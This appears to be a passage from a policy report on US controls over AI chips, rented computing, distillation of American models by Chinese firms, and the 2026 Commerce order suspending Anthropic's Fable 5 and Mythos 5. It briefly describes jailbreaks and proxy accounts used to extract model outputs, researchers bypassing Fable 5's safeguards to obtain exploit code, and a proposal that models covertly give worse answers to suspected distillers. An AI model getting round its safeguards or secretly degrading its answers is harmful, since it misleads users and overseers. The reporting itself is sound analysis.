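TPP measures speed but not duration of use. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 H100s for one day exceeds the threshold, but one that rents 700 for five years does not, even though the second company gets about 128 times as much computing. A customer below the threshold can therefore continue experiments and small training runs for as long as it pays.

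A customer that rents from several sites may still reach the limit, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. Suppose two sites each provide Chinese customers with 500 H100s, or 7.9 million TPP each. Neither site reaches the threshold alone, but if they are linked, the total is 15.8 million and the operator needs a licence.

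Operators therefore have a reason to separate their sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider whether to keep computing for Chinese customers apart from the rest. Separation makes it difficult to train one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results. It is less of a problem for a chatbot, since different sites can answer different users. As a result, the threshold is likely to hinder large training runs more than everyday use of finished models.

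The rule is not entirely clear about whose computing counts toward the threshold. BIS refers in one place to access for "an entity" and in others to "companies". Morrison Foerster's account suggests that a data centre must add up the computing used by all its Chinese customers. On that reading, ten unrelated Chinese companies renting 100 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, although none of them could train a large model alone.

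### What suppliers and operators must know

A supplier needs the new data-centre licence only if it has "knowledge" of the intended use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes being aware that the use is highly probable, and BIS can infer it if a company deliberately avoids finding out. BIS expects chip exporters, foreign factories and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A distributor that ships 5,000 chips to a new company with no known customers and a Chinese investor could have trouble claiming it didn't know the intended use.

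A supplier's responsibility depends on what it knew when it shipped the chips. If a data centre later starts serving Chinese customers, responsibility passes to its owner or operator, or to whoever else makes the transfer. The operator needs a licence for the new use even if the chips never leave the building and the operator had no part in the original purchase.

Operators that exceeded the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A pending application may not be enough. Those that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions". They seem to risk losing their supply of new chips, but the wording does not require them to switch off the old ones. That risk would be serious for an operator that expects to replace its equipment every few years, but might not be for one that plans to close its data centre soon.

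The different tests produce some odd results. The examples below assume that nobody involved is on the Entity List, there is no military use, and no operator has other chips serving Chinese customers.

| Transaction | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H200s go from the United States to a Chinese company in Hangzhou | Yes | Destination; case-by-case review if the January conditions are met |
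| 1,000 B200s go to the same company | Yes | Destination; presumption of denial |
| 1,000 H200s go to its subsidiary in Malaysia | Yes | Destination and headquarters; presumption of denial under the January rule |
| 1,000 H200s go to a Mexican operator that rents them all to Chinese companies | Yes | End use, at 15.8 million TPP; case-by-case review |
| 500 H200s go to the same operator for the same purpose | No | 7.9 million TPP is below the threshold |
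| 500 H200s go to a Malaysian operator with no Chinese customers | Yes | Destination |
| 500 H200s go to an American cloud company in Malaysia for its own use | No | Exempt if the supplier files reports |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H200s in Virginia | Apparently not | The chips never leave the United States |

The Virginia case arises because the BIS rule controls exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip that stays in Virginia goes through none of these. US courts and investigators can at least reach an American data centre, so the gap may be less worrying than a similar one in Malaysia.

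### Disputed points

Some lawyers and members of Congress had doubted that BIS could regulate remote access under existing law. Many people saw a gap in the agency's authority, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to close that gap. The bill would let BIS license remote access and punish violations as it does for physical exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

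A company challenging the November rule could cite this bill as evidence that Congress had not yet given BIS the power it was using. BIS could answer that it still regulates goods, as it does when it forbids the use of an otherwise legal chip in a missile. That answer is stronger for a new shipment than for a data centre that bought its chips years ago and has just signed up a Chinese customer, because in the second case only the service changes.

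The legality of older rentals is also disputed. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier deployments for Chinese customers "significant but contestable". Operators had relied on the opinions of 2009 and 2014, and according to Wiley, US export controls did not bar such access before November. If BIS now considers that some of these projects already needed a licence, operators could face penalties for business they believed was legal.

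Another difficulty is the exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance and Alibaba both run such systems on a very large scale, and the same chips can also train a language model. A data centre that relies on the exemption would have to know what its customer is running, but many cloud customers expect to keep that private.

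The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by Stan, said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS will still have to interpret the rule and decide on the licences.

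Those decisions will determine how strict the policy is in practice, because BIS has promised to review both H200 sales to China and large rentals abroad case by case. One argument for treating rentals more leniently is that a Malaysian operator can cut off a customer within minutes if US officials object, whereas they cannot switch off a chip that a Chinese company owns in Hangzhou. But the January conditions limit how many chips can go to China, and the November rule sets no comparable cap on how much computing BIS may license.

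Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the November rule, which leaves BIS just over four weeks to make changes before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be among the main subjects of the comments.

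## How Chinese developers still get chips, computing and American model outputs

Chinese companies have built models close to the frontier with far less computing power than their American rivals have. They buy some foreign chips legally, get others through smugglers, rent computing power abroad and increasingly use Chinese chips. They also save some work by training their models on the outputs of American models.

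ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tries to count every AI chip that Chinese companies can use, mostly from sales up to the end of 2025. It converts them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half an H100.

| Channel | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
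| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Rented computing outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers had sold worldwide. Epoch AI puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it counts only chips that Chinese companies own and leaves out smuggled ones. Smuggling and rental make up about half of ChinaTalk's total and are its least certain figures.

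### Licensed sales

Most of the chips that China has bought legally are old or slow. ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s, which together have the computing power of only 224,000 H100s. That comparison understates the H20's value for running trained models, because the chip has fast memory. When Washington allowed sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports.

Licensed sales could in principle become one of the largest channels. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January 2026 rule could allow exports of up to one million chips such as Nvidia's H200. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so a million of them would provide more than twice the computing power of all China's earlier legal chip purchases.

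But a buyer could hardly meet both governments' conditions. According to the newsletter AI Central, Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to restrict Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed in April that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies could order the chip only after several months, and only for specific institutions and uses.

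Beijing's reluctance is partly a response to the changes in American policy. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes a widespread worry in China that H200s would make the country's AI depend on a supply that Washington could cut off at will.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer and higher estimate of smuggling than ChinaTalk's. It puts the total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of China's computing power, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone.

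Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It collected public allegations about chips leaving the legal supply chain, reduced the total to account for false or exaggerated claims, and then scaled it up to include undetected cases. This gave a median of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave about 700,000. Journalists had been able to find and talk to dealers because selling these chips is legal inside China.

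The estimate depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had found about a quarter of the smuggled chips, but considered anything from 10% to 80% plausible. If 100,000 smuggled chips were known, the true total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80% and a million at 10%.

The known cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion in servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Both were still allegations when Epoch AI published its report in April 2026.

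Trade statistics provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Countries often record the same trade differently, for example when goods pass through a third port, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling, but recording differences alone seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

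A count of smuggled chips may overstate their usefulness. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and that nobody knows how well other engineers could do it.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, including at least 136,000 graphics processors. Nvidia found only about 86,000 when it catalogued Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes. About 50,000 are therefore unaccounted for, and most seem to be from Nvidia's powerful Blackwell generation.

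US investigators suspect Megaspeed of sending chips to China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a different suspicion, that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access. Sending the chips to China would have been illegal, but renting out access to them was generally legal at the time. The missing chips could also be in storage, at a site Nvidia did not visit, or with a buyer in another country. Epoch AI's calculation allows for the possibility that none reached China.

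The Commerce Department began examining Megaspeed in 2024. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry* summarises a New York Times report, based on unnamed officials, that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025. The lawyer reportedly cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. Rhodium Group cites reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after this contact and waited months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". No charges were public as of 1 December 2026.

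The Megaspeed case became a scandal in November 2026, when leaks revealed that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive. The executive is suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, which Huang disputes. Huang resigned at the board's request and returned less than two weeks later. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other organisations in South-East Asia to the Entity List, which restricts new supplies but does not recover chips already supplied.

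Huang's account of Megaspeed changed within two days. In a statement to House committees on 1 December, he wrote that the company "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". In the version for the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he wrote, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, noted that proof of diversion would not necessarily contradict the second statement.

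In more than eleven hours of closed questioning in the House, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang accepted that some of the company's chips had ended up in China but said it had not known (Gioino 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). He told the Senate committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China (opening statement in Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

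Ignorance may not be a complete defence for Nvidia, because the export rules define knowledge broadly. A Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which should show what officials told the company about Megaspeed. The Senate committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Rented data centres in other countries

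In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in South-East Asian data centres to train their latest language models. TechSpot quotes a data-centre executive in Singapore calling such arrangements "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers who wanted the best hardware and a legal structure.

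Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimates the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the computing power left for commercial rent after King subtracted sales to China, chips owned by companies that do not offer cloud services, and capacity that American frontier developers use. The lower figure comes from deals that journalists and companies have reported, and King thinks the true number is probably close to it.

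Alibaba's and ByteDance's reported use suggests that Chinese companies can use this computing for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data between China and the foreign sites. The delay is a serious problem if a developer splits one training run between China and Malaysia, but much less of one if all the chips are in the same building and staff in China only send instructions.

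The rental rule of November 2026 could close much of this channel. Tencent's 15,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 540 million, 45 times the new threshold. Many Chinese customers have contracts of five to seven years, so some operators now need licences for business they had counted on into the 2030s.

By late November, some data centres in Asia were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The cost of renting an Nvidia B300 had fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. A loss of Chinese demand could explain the fall, but rental prices can change for many other reasons.

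### Huawei and other Chinese chips

Huawei makes more AI chips than any other Chinese company. Epoch AI expects it to produce about 1.5 million in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, compared with 5.9 million from Nvidia. The difference in computing power is much larger because the average Nvidia chip is between six and seven times as fast:

Huawei: 1.5 million chips × 0.59 ≈ 880,000 H100-equivalents

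Nvidia: 5.9 million chips × 3.9 ≈ 23 million H100-equivalents

Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data. About a third of Huawei's chips in 2026 use foreign HBM from stockpiles or smugglers. Another half use slower memory, which works reasonably well for processing prompts but slows the model when it generates answers. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own HBM supply that year would raise the figure to only about 11%.

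Huawei also depends on a Chinese chipmaker, SMIC, that cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's process fits about half as many transistors into the same area as the one used for Nvidia's latest chips. Huawei tries to compensate by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384, compared with 72 in a standard Nvidia rack.

Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when performance is measured per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the better version of the Ascend 950, but that the two may offer about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei's chips could therefore be a reasonable choice for running finished models, even if they are a poor choice for training. Nvidia's better software probably widens its lead in practice.

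Huawei supplies about half of the AI chips sold by Chinese companies. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese makers had delivered 1.65 million AI chips and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen below 60%. Alibaba's chip unit is probably the second-largest Chinese supplier. ChinaTalk estimates that it has sold 470,000 chips, with the combined computing power of only about 70,000 Nvidia H100s.

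The largest Chinese data centres are correspondingly small. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents and its capital cost at $6.4 billion. The site is one of the biggest in China, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee.

### How distillation works

Distillation gives a developer training data, not chips, but good data can reduce the amount of computing and human work it needs. The stronger model is called the teacher and the one in training is the student. In its simplest form, distillation has four steps:

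1. The developer chooses a skill, such as fixing software, and collects thousands of tasks that require it.
2. It sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, with the reasoning behind them if the teacher reveals it.
3. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the mathematics.
4. It trains the student to reproduce the answers that remain.

In the last step, the student sees the task and predicts the teacher's answer one token at a time. Training adjusts its weights to reduce the following total:

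L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the task, yₜ is token number t of the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gave that token. A token that the student gave a 1% probability adds about 4.6 to the total, while one it gave a 90% probability adds about 0.1. Over many examples, the student learns to write what the teacher would have written.

A small number of examples can be enough for a narrow purpose. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then further trained an existing Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The article carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters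 that the method is attractive because a developer can reuse the result of one expensive query many times.

Reuters found that distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller and cheaper model, but cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. The smaller model does not receive the leading model's weights, and it learns little about skills that the examples leave out. Distillation also requires a capable base model. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 billion distilled tokens would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations, one two-thousandth of what its initial training on 20 trillion tokens would take. Most of the computing still goes into the base model, and the developer also needs chips to serve its customers. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

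### The accusation against six companies

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory said the companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges with Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory called distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

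The advisory is unusually specific about which models each company targeted, but the release dates limit how some of them could have been used. SecureWorld reports that DeepSeek used its campaign to train V3 and R1, and lists GPT-5 among the targets. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, months before GPT-5 came out, so GPT-5's answers could have helped only with later versions or other models. Moonshot allegedly used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but it announced K3 little more than five weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5. That is enough time to improve a model in the last stage of training, but hardly enough to build one.

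The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost for V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, so it was not the full cost of developing the model even without distillation.

The agencies' only statement on the Chinese state's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not claim the government directed them. Reuters found Chinese government documents that encourage distillation in general, but none that tell companies to distil American models.

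At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told the US Commerce Department that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. The same month, China's commerce ministry said many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). After the advisory, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

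American companies base products on Chinese open models, as Hsiao (2026) describes in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Many Chinese licences permit this. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, although distillation itself is not illegal.

People close to the matter disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, called theft "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress, according to Just Security.

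The best evidence that distillation matters is that Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was delayed after American companies made distillation harder. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November 2026, and The Business Times cites a person familiar with the matter who attributed the delay partly to stronger safeguards against distillation. This suggests that American model outputs were valuable to Z.ai, but one anonymous account of one late model cannot show that they were the main reason for its progress.

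### Making distillation harder

The White House raised distillation publicly in April 2026. In a memo to federal agencies, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract capabilities from American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). TechRadar reported that the State Department sent a cable asking American diplomats to raise the issue with foreign governments.

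The September advisory recommends that AI companies look for groups of accounts that behave alike and for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. It also recommends that they share intelligence with cloud companies and with one another. This could be difficult for competitors, and the advisory does not specify who would organise the exchange or what legal protection the companies would have.

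Its most controversial suggestion is that companies secretly give worse answers to suspected distillers. If the distiller does not notice, the poor answers end up in the student model's training data. But a business that sends millions of legitimate requests may look much like a distiller, and an innocent customer could not know why the model got worse.

### Evidence that the controls cause delay

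Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that the company expects this interval to grow to twelve months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. A company's newest model is on average half a release interval old, so doubling the interval to twelve months would make Moonshot's newest model about three months older on average, even if each new model were as good on release as before.

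This is a worst-case forecast. The November rule still allows rentals below the threshold, and BIS may license larger ones. Z.ai has already faced a delay, but the person who described it mainly blamed developments before the rule, including safeguards against distillation. The new restrictions could push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

China's shortage of chips is better documented than how the shortage affects its models. Epoch AI found that China's share of the computing power in leading AI chips had fallen over time, although the figures exclude smuggled chips. The long contracts in Malaysia and the money dealers make from smuggled Blackwells are also signs that Chinese companies cannot get all the computing they want at home.

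### Evidence that Chinese companies adapt

Chinese developers are learning to do more with fewer chips. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion. GLM-5.5 was supposed to have about three trillion, so Z.ai seems to have found at least a partial substitute while it waits for the larger model.

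Chinese developers are also using domestic chips for more of their computing. AI Central reports that Huawei's Ascend 950PR runs DeepSeek V4 for users, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs too. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the food-delivery company Meituan that it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

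Meituan's claim is plausible in theory. If each of the cluster's 50,000 chips were half as fast as an H100, the cluster would match 25,000 H100s and, at 40% of top speed, could finish a training run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks. The hard part is keeping the chips working together when some fail and the software is less mature than Nvidia's. Even if the run took several times as long, a large company could afford it. But Meituan could not easily repeat it many times, and developers need many experiments to find a better design.

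### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because analysts can't observe how China would have progressed without them. The controls also changed so often that no set of rules applied for long. Chinese companies could still buy the H800 in 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, so models released since then may have relied partly on chips the US had allowed.

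The size of the gap between Chinese and American models does not show whether export controls work. A gap of a few months might mean that the controls have failed, or that there would have been no gap without them. Distillation makes the gap even harder to interpret because it lets a Chinese company benefit indirectly from American chips. If Chinese developers become more efficient, the chip shortage could be the reason, but American companies also look for ways to save computing, even though export controls don't restrict their supply.

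Beijing's own decisions also affect the outcome. It was trying to replace foreign chips years before the controls of October 2022, and it has turned away American chips that Washington was willing to let it buy. The Cipher Brief argues that the controls gained time but promoted self-reliance. The controls may well have sped up the move to domestic chips, but they probably did not start it.

### Tighter controls, more sales or a middle course

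Advocates of tight controls think computing power is America's greatest advantage and that China cannot replace the missing chips soon. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that even if Huawei made a hundred times as many AI chips by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the advantage matters more as developers train larger models and run more experiments. Selling China a million H200s would be a serious mistake on this view, because the chips would add more computing power than Huawei's entire 2026 output.

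Huang and others warn that controls push China towards self-reliance, and they want to sell it more chips. They argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, bring in money for American companies, and would let Washington threaten to cut off the supply in a crisis. But Beijing stops its companies from buying H200s because it fears dependence, so it is unlikely to let them become dependent.

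Rhodium Group modelled both approaches. In its more commercial scenario, Chinese companies rent American computing through the big US cloud providers. In the stricter one, the US enforces its controls on rental and smuggling and withdraws licences for the H200. The table shows how many times as much computing power the United States would have in 2030 as Chinese companies could use:

| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
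|---|---|---|
| More commercial | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 17 times | 5 times |

If US policy has no influence on Chinese chip production, strict controls give the United States a larger lead in either column. But if strict controls make Chinese production grow quickly and sales would keep it slow, the 2030 lead is five times under either policy. The dispute is therefore largely about how much American policy affects Beijing's investment in chips. Beijing's resistance to the H20 and H200 suggests that it would invest heavily either way, which favours strict controls. These would also widen the lead sooner, since Rhodium Group expects them to double it in 2027, from 6 to 12 times.

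Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled compromise of some sales, some licensed rental and uneven enforcement. This would let Washington keep some revenue and learn more about what Chinese customers do. The danger is that China gets enough American computing to stay close to the frontier while it keeps building its own industry.

Any of these policies would need better enforcement. The American Action Forum, a think tank, says that officials cannot track AI chips effectively at scale and that buyers can work through subsidiaries and intermediaries. Commerce added Megaspeed to the Entity List about two years after it first asked questions about the company. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served Chinese companies, and none would say. ChinaTalk wants a rule, which the Biden administration proposed in January 2024, that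 would require cloud companies to identify their customers.

China can also retaliate against strict controls. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and weapons. In October 2025, ten days after BIS extended the Entity List to companies owned by listed ones, Beijing announced sweeping export controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended their measures under the trade truce that followed, so the threat worked, at least for a time. Despite fear of a similar response, Washington restricted rented computing in November 2026, days before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Rhodium Group still expects concern about retaliation to keep the administration from committing fully to strict controls.

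## US controls on foreign access to American models

Chip controls limit what Chinese developers can build for themselves. Washington can also try to limit how foreigners use American companies' existing models, by controlling either the export of model weights or the use of models that stay on their developers' servers. BIS wrote a general control on weights in 2025 but never enforced it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted foreign use of two of Anthropic's hosted models, and Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone.

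### Why weights and hosted use differ

A model's weights are a set of files. If Anthropic copied them to a data centre in Frankfurt, they would cross a border much as software on a disk does. Export law routinely deals with such transfers.

When a customer in Frankfurt uses a model on a server in Virginia, only the prompt and the answer cross the border, not the model's weights or code. BIS has traditionally treated this kind of cloud software as a service outside its rules.

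The two controls also affect different people. A control on use affects every customer abroad, but ordinary customers would hardly notice a control on weights. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that a control on weights would mostly affect an American developer's own foreign employees, possibly including some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model.

### The abandoned control on weights

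The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 added export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 to the US control list. The new category covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) excluded published weights and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so the control would have narrowed as open-weight models improved.

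The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also applied to some weights produced abroad. If an Indian company had trained a large closed model on Nvidia chips covered by US controls, it would have needed a licence to export the weights, even after retraining or compressing them. Companies based in 18 allied countries and partners could have received American weights without a licence if they stored them securely.

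BIS never enforced the rule. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, decided that BIS's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The Act requires agencies to send new rules to Congress. BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, Morrison Foerster reported.

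The category was therefore still in the regulations when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June, although some legal commentators thought it had been removed. It would have been of little use to the department, because Anthropic's customers did not receive model weights.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards that blocked most requests related to hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it for cyber defence. A person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

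Three days later, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees but not foreigners with permanent residence in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

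BIS had sent many such letters about chips, usually concerning particular foreign buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

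The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the former White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. In his view, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

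Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) says officials were also concerned that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms provider. If that was the main problem, removing one partner would have been a much smaller step than barring every foreigner.

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In later tests, every other model the company tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but if the results are right, the order barred foreigners from using an American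 model because of a capability that a Chinese model also had.

Anthropic's relations with the administration were already bad. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it sought to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that some observers therefore saw the order as punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release," a government will eventually believe you.

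### How access returned

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities and whether the department had tested those models by the same standard (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

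Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers met officials almost every day. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. He did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

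Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide on 1 July, nearly 19 days after Anthropic switched it off. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that, under the terms, Anthropic would tell the government about malicious use, search for security risks and deal with them, and contribute to standards for later models.

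Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a longer list of commitments:

- earlier government access to powerful new models and their safeguards
- prompt notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research and government testing
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

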